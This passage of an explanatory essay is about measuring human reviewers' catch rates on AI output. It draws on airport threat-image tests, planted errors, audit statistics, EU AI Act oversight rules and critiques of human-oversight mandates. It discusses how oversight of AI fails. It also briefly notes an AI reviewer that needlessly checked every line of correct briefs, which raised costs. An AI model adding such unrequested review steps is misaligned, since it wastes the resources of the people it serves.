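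*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the scores with the results of about 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more fake threats also caught more real items, so the scores distinguish better screeners from worse ones. But the scores overstate how much screeners catch. Screeners found 79% of the real items, while their average score on fake threats rose to around 90% during the study.

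Some fake threats are easy to spot because they look wrong, such as a bomb at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 screeners for *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* and found such flaws in about one image in six. They estimate that without these flaws, screeners at the airport that supplied the images would miss 12.8% of fake threats instead of 11.7%. Odd-looking images therefore seem to explain only a small part of a ten-point gap. Screeners may also recognise images they have seen before.

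Covert tests can also understate how carefully screeners check. Good Morning America quotes a US official's statement that testers often make these tests "as difficult as possible", so a low score may reflect the testers' inside knowledge of the checkpoint more than the screeners' carelessness.

Who runs the test also matters. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019), a report by the US Congress's audit office, compared covert tests run by airport staff with the same tests run by a team from the security agency's headquarters. At passenger checkpoints, the airport staff consistently recorded higher detection rates. One likely reason is that screeners could tell when they were being tested. At one airport, GAO's auditors saw the local test coordinator standing at the checkpoint during tests. At another, a screener told them that colleagues often recognised a test because the staff always used the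 same bag. The agency had been reporting the airport staff's higher figures to the White House budget office.

### Planting mistakes in an AI's work

An organisation can test reviewers who work with AI by planting items that have a known answer and a wrong AI verdict. Bono built the missed attacks in the phishing trial this way. A team could do the same in live work, as long as the software cancels the reviewer's decision on each planted item before it takes effect.

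The catch rate can depend heavily on which errors are planted. In Lijo's experiment, the AI reviewer caught 89% of the planted errors that used another company's figure, but only 44% to 67% of each of the other kinds. A figure from another company appears twice in the same brief, which makes it easier to notice. A manager who planted only such errors would report a catch rate of 89% and learn little about the other kinds. Mistakes that the AI has actually made are better to plant, although a collection of them includes only those that somebody found.

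Reviewers can also score well by rejecting everything. The airport system in Buser and colleagues' study had no usable count of false alarms, so it could not have identified a screener who rejected everything. An organisation can detect this by also including items known to be correct.

A fair score for an individual takes many planted errors. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in ability rather than luck. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

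kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

On average, a screener had to see 125 fake threats in six months for their score to reach a reliability of 0.7, which is enough to compare groups. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for someone's job. That took 214 fake threats, and 0.9 took 481. The numbers rose over the four years as most screeners came close to a perfect score and became harder to tell apart. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

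A moderator who handles 1,500 posts a day, 3% of them planted, would see 125 planted errors in under three days. At the same rate, a security analyst who handles 50 alerts a day would need about four months of work. Measuring a whole team is quicker because its members' results can be pooled. If the team catches 80 of 100 planted errors, its true catch rate on errors of that kind is probably between 71% and 87%.

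Planting errors may also improve the checking, because reviewers see errors more often and get regular feedback. The measured rate then applies to a queue with planted errors, and could fall if the planting stopped. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who presses the button and learns that there is no fake threat may conclude that the bag is safe, even when the suspicious object is a real threat. They therefore recommend also keeping covert tests.

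### Redoing a sample without the AI

Planted errors are artificial, so an organisation also needs to know how reviewers handle the AI's real errors. It can give a random sample of finished items to a second reviewer who sees neither the AI's verdict nor the first reviewer's decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, discusses such checks in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). A second person who confirms or challenges the first decision has time to reflect on it, but may be swayed by it. Having the two judge separately avoids that influence.

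The same guidance cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. Like other agreement rates, this figure does not show how often the officers accepted a wrong recommendation. To measure that, experts would have to assess a sample of the same cases without seeing the system's score.

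An organisation can also use two separate reviews to estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. Suppose each reviewer finds 40 errors in the same sample, and the second reviewer's 40 include 32, or 80%, of those the first reviewer found. If the second reviewer also caught 80% of the errors the first reviewer missed, the sample contains 40 / 0.8 = 50 errors. Together the reviewers found 48 different errors, so two remain undiscovered.

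The estimate is too high when some errors are hard for everyone to spot. If the sample contained another 20 errors that neither reviewer could recognise, each would have caught 40 of 70, or 57%, while the calculation still gave 80%. Two people with the same training may well miss the same errors. In content moderation, where even trained labellers often disagree, reviewers' decisions may also differ because of opinion rather than a missed error.

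An audit can show a false difference between work done with and without AI if the auditor finds some kinds of error more easily than others. For example, if the auditor easily spots typing mistakes but not plausible inventions, AI-assisted work may look cleaner than it is. Lijo points out that an auditor who misses the same share of errors in both kinds of work will only understate a real difference.

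### How many clean audits are enough?

An organisation that wants to stop reviewing some of the AI's output needs evidence that errors there are rare. If the true error rate is r, the chance that k randomly chosen items are all correct is (1 − r)^k. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, the organisation needs enough clean items to make that chance 5% or less:

k ≥ ln 20 / −ln(1 − r) ≈ 3/r

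| Error rate to rule out | Clean audits needed |
|---|---|
| 4.5% | about 67 |
| 0.85% | about 350 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |

Checking stops being worthwhile below a rate of 0.85% in Lijo's main example and 4.5% in the AI reviewer experiment. Auditing 350 alerts at 2.4 minutes each takes 14 hours. Auditing 350 items would take about 640 hours if each took 109 minutes, the time experts needed to review a piece of work in OpenAI's GDPval test.

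All the audits must be clean, because a single error among 350 items raises the upper limit from 0.85% to about 1.3%. The calculation also assumes that the auditor notices every error. An auditor who catches 80% of errors would need about 440 clean items to support the same claim.

Lijo's experiment shows that such a count can prevent unnecessary review. An AI model wrote 140 briefs with no planted errors, and all of them were correct. This puts the model's error rate below 2.1%, although the briefs came from only 20 sets of company filings, so they provide somewhat less evidence than 140 unrelated ones. Checking was worthwhile only above an error rate of 4.5%, so this model's briefs didn't need review. But an AI reviewer without access to this record checked every line of 20 of them and corrected nothing. Writing and reviewing the briefs this way cost 2.2 times as much as having a stronger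 model write them alone.

The rule can give false reassurance when threats are very rare. In the supercomputing centre's queue, only about 0.01% of alerts came from successful attacks, so an AI that labelled every alert harmless would still pass an audit of 350 random alerts about 97% of the time. To show that an AI missed fewer than 2% of those attacks, the centre would have to show that missed attacks made up fewer than two in a million of all alerts. It would need to audit about 1.5 million random alerts and find no missed attacks. Planting about 150 attacks in the queue would be enough if the AI caught them all, but the result would hold only for attacks like those.

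Random samples of cleared items are more useful where errors are more common, but an average error rate can hide a group of items that the AI handles badly. If 10% of a platform's posts are in a language the AI handles badly, a random sample of 300 posts contains about 30 in that language. Finding no errors in those 30 only rules out an error rate above 9.5% for that language. The EDPS recommends samples that represent different groups, with more scrutiny where the risk is high or the AI is unsure. An organisation that audits one in ten uncertain clearances and one in 100 confident ones must give each error found among the confident ones ten times the weight, or its overall estimate will be wrong.

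Sampling also has drawbacks for the people affected. The EDPS points out that auditors examine decisions after they have taken effect, and that someone whose case is not in the sample may never learn of a mistake.

### Why an old audit stops counting

The 350 clean items came from one model working on one kind of item. A new version of the model, or a change to its instructions or the records it can search, may lead to different mistakes, even if there are fewer overall.

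The queue can change while the model stays the same. Attackers find new methods, users invent new slang, and a company that buys another business inherits unfamiliar systems. Reviewers change too, and a good result may lead them to trust the AI more and check less.

A team that audits 30 items a week needs about 12 weeks to reach 350. If its supplier replaces the model every two months, the team will never finish auditing one version before the next arrives. It could audit faster, delay the update, or accept a weaker claim. If it found no errors in eight weeks of audits, or 240 items, it could rule out an error rate above about 1.2%.

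### Why an organisation may prefer not to know

An organisation that can afford these tests may still have reasons to avoid them. If it judges reviewers by closing or handling time, a test that showed they were approving work carelessly would also discredit those time targets.

Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and staff were supposed to review the resulting debt notices. According to the EDPS, many staff processed them without proper review because internal policies and performance targets put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy. In Poland, some managers discouraged employment advisers from overriding a system that sorted job seekers, or forbade them to, because they feared scrutiny from above.

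Time records can expose the worst cases. The moderators in India whom Chatterjee interviewed had 15 to 20 seconds for each item. If a proper check takes two minutes and reviewers average 20 seconds per item, most items are not being properly checked.

Ordinary statistics can look healthy while review gets worse. *Flow-by-Flow* separates the errors an institution finds from those it misses. If V is the number of items, p the share with an error and d the chance that a reviewer detects one, then

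errors found = Vpd
errors missed = Vp(1 − d)

Suppose 5% of items contain an error. Reviewers who check 1,000 items and catch 80% of the errors find 40 and miss 10. If the volume doubles and hurried reviewers catch only 40%, they still find 40 but miss 60. A manager who tracks only the number of errors found would see no change.

Blame makes the problem worse, because the person who signed is easy to identify when something goes wrong. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb blame that might otherwise fall on the system. An organisation can call a failure one employee's lapse if it has never measured its catch rate, but if it had measured a rate of 25%, it would have to explain why it relied on the review at all. The EDPS recommends that investigators ask why the system produced more alerts than people could manage, as well as why a particular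 person missed one.

Individual reviewers face similar pressure and may avoid overruling the AI for fear that it will turn out to be right. Planted errors can add to this fear if managers use the results to discipline people, especially when each person has seen too few planted errors to be scored reliably.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Companies that supply a high-risk system must enable its overseers, where appropriate and proportionate, to understand its limits, watch for malfunctions and "remain aware" of automation bias (European Commission, *Article 14*). The Act's list of high-risk uses does not name content moderation or the triage of security alerts.

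These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, but the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026).

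Article 14 does not set a catch rate or require anyone to measure one. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the awareness duty is hard to enforce, and that the law focuses on suppliers and does too little to address design and context as causes of the bias. A supplier can put a warning in the manual, but the organisation that uses the system decides how many cases each person must clear per hour. General warnings also did little in the experiments on automation bias.

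Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to decide complaints about moderation decisions under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. It does not set a minimum time per complaint or a required level of accuracy.

The EDPS guidance gives more practical detail than either provision. It recommends regular external audits and describes threat image projection as a way to keep overseers alert. But it offers no legal interpretation and creates no duties. It also says that standard measures of how well human oversight works are urgently needed, which confirms that none is in general use.

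None of the three therefore requires a measured catch rate. Airport security is stricter. Buser and colleagues report that the EU requires extra training for baggage screeners who score below a set threshold on projected threats. The AI Act could still move in that direction. The delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to write technical standards, which could include a test with known errors, and a company that follows a published standard will be presumed to comply.

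### Can a duty to review do harm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. People often cannot provide the oversight the rules expect, yet the rules reassure the public, give agencies a justification for using faulty systems, and shift responsibility to front-line workers. Green would instead make agencies show in advance that a system is suitable and that people can oversee it effectively, and then submit that evidence to public review.

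The EDPS gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. Its suppliers relied on doctors to catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time or understanding to challenge its recommendations.

Defenders of human oversight can accept much of this criticism and still want to require oversight. The EDPS treats it as one safeguard among several and says it cannot make up for a defective system. Johann Laux, whose proposal the guidance describes, assumes that overseers will sometimes be biased or wrong. He would rotate them, have several people decide together, publish the results of tests of their performance, and let affected people challenge decisions in court. He concedes that these measures cannot guarantee safe AI. Removing the human reviewer would not make the system more accurate, and would leave affected people with fewer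 ways to object.

Publishing test results would meet part of Green's objection, since an agency could no longer cite a review that caught few errors as proof of safety. It would not by itself solve the problem of volume. *Flow-by-Flow*, from August 2026, argues that review becomes a formality once the work persistently exceeds the time available. Reviewers can keep up only if

V × L ≤ C

where L is the time that a proper review of one item takes and C is the total time reviewers have. AI can make V grow by a percentage each year, while hiring usually adds a fixed number of people. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the staff once delays the point of overload by ln 2 / ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years.

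Harmful approvals can increase even as AI becomes more accurate. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, AI triples the number of applications to a regulator and better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. *Flow-by-Flow* also argues that if other AI systems do the checking and a person remains accountable, someone must verify those systems too. This argument is less persuasive where a checking system's accuracy can be measured, since a person can audit a sample of its work without repeating all of it.

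The argument also applies only to fields such as patent examination, where anyone can submit work, mistakes have serious consequences and no mechanical test can settle whether an item is correct. A hospital with a fixed number of patients may be able to keep up. The growth rates are assumptions, and nobody has measured C for most kinds of review. *Flow-by-Flow* suggests estimating C by comparing error rates at different workloads, then keeping intake below the point where errors start to rise. The organisation could later plant errors to check whether that limit was still low enough.
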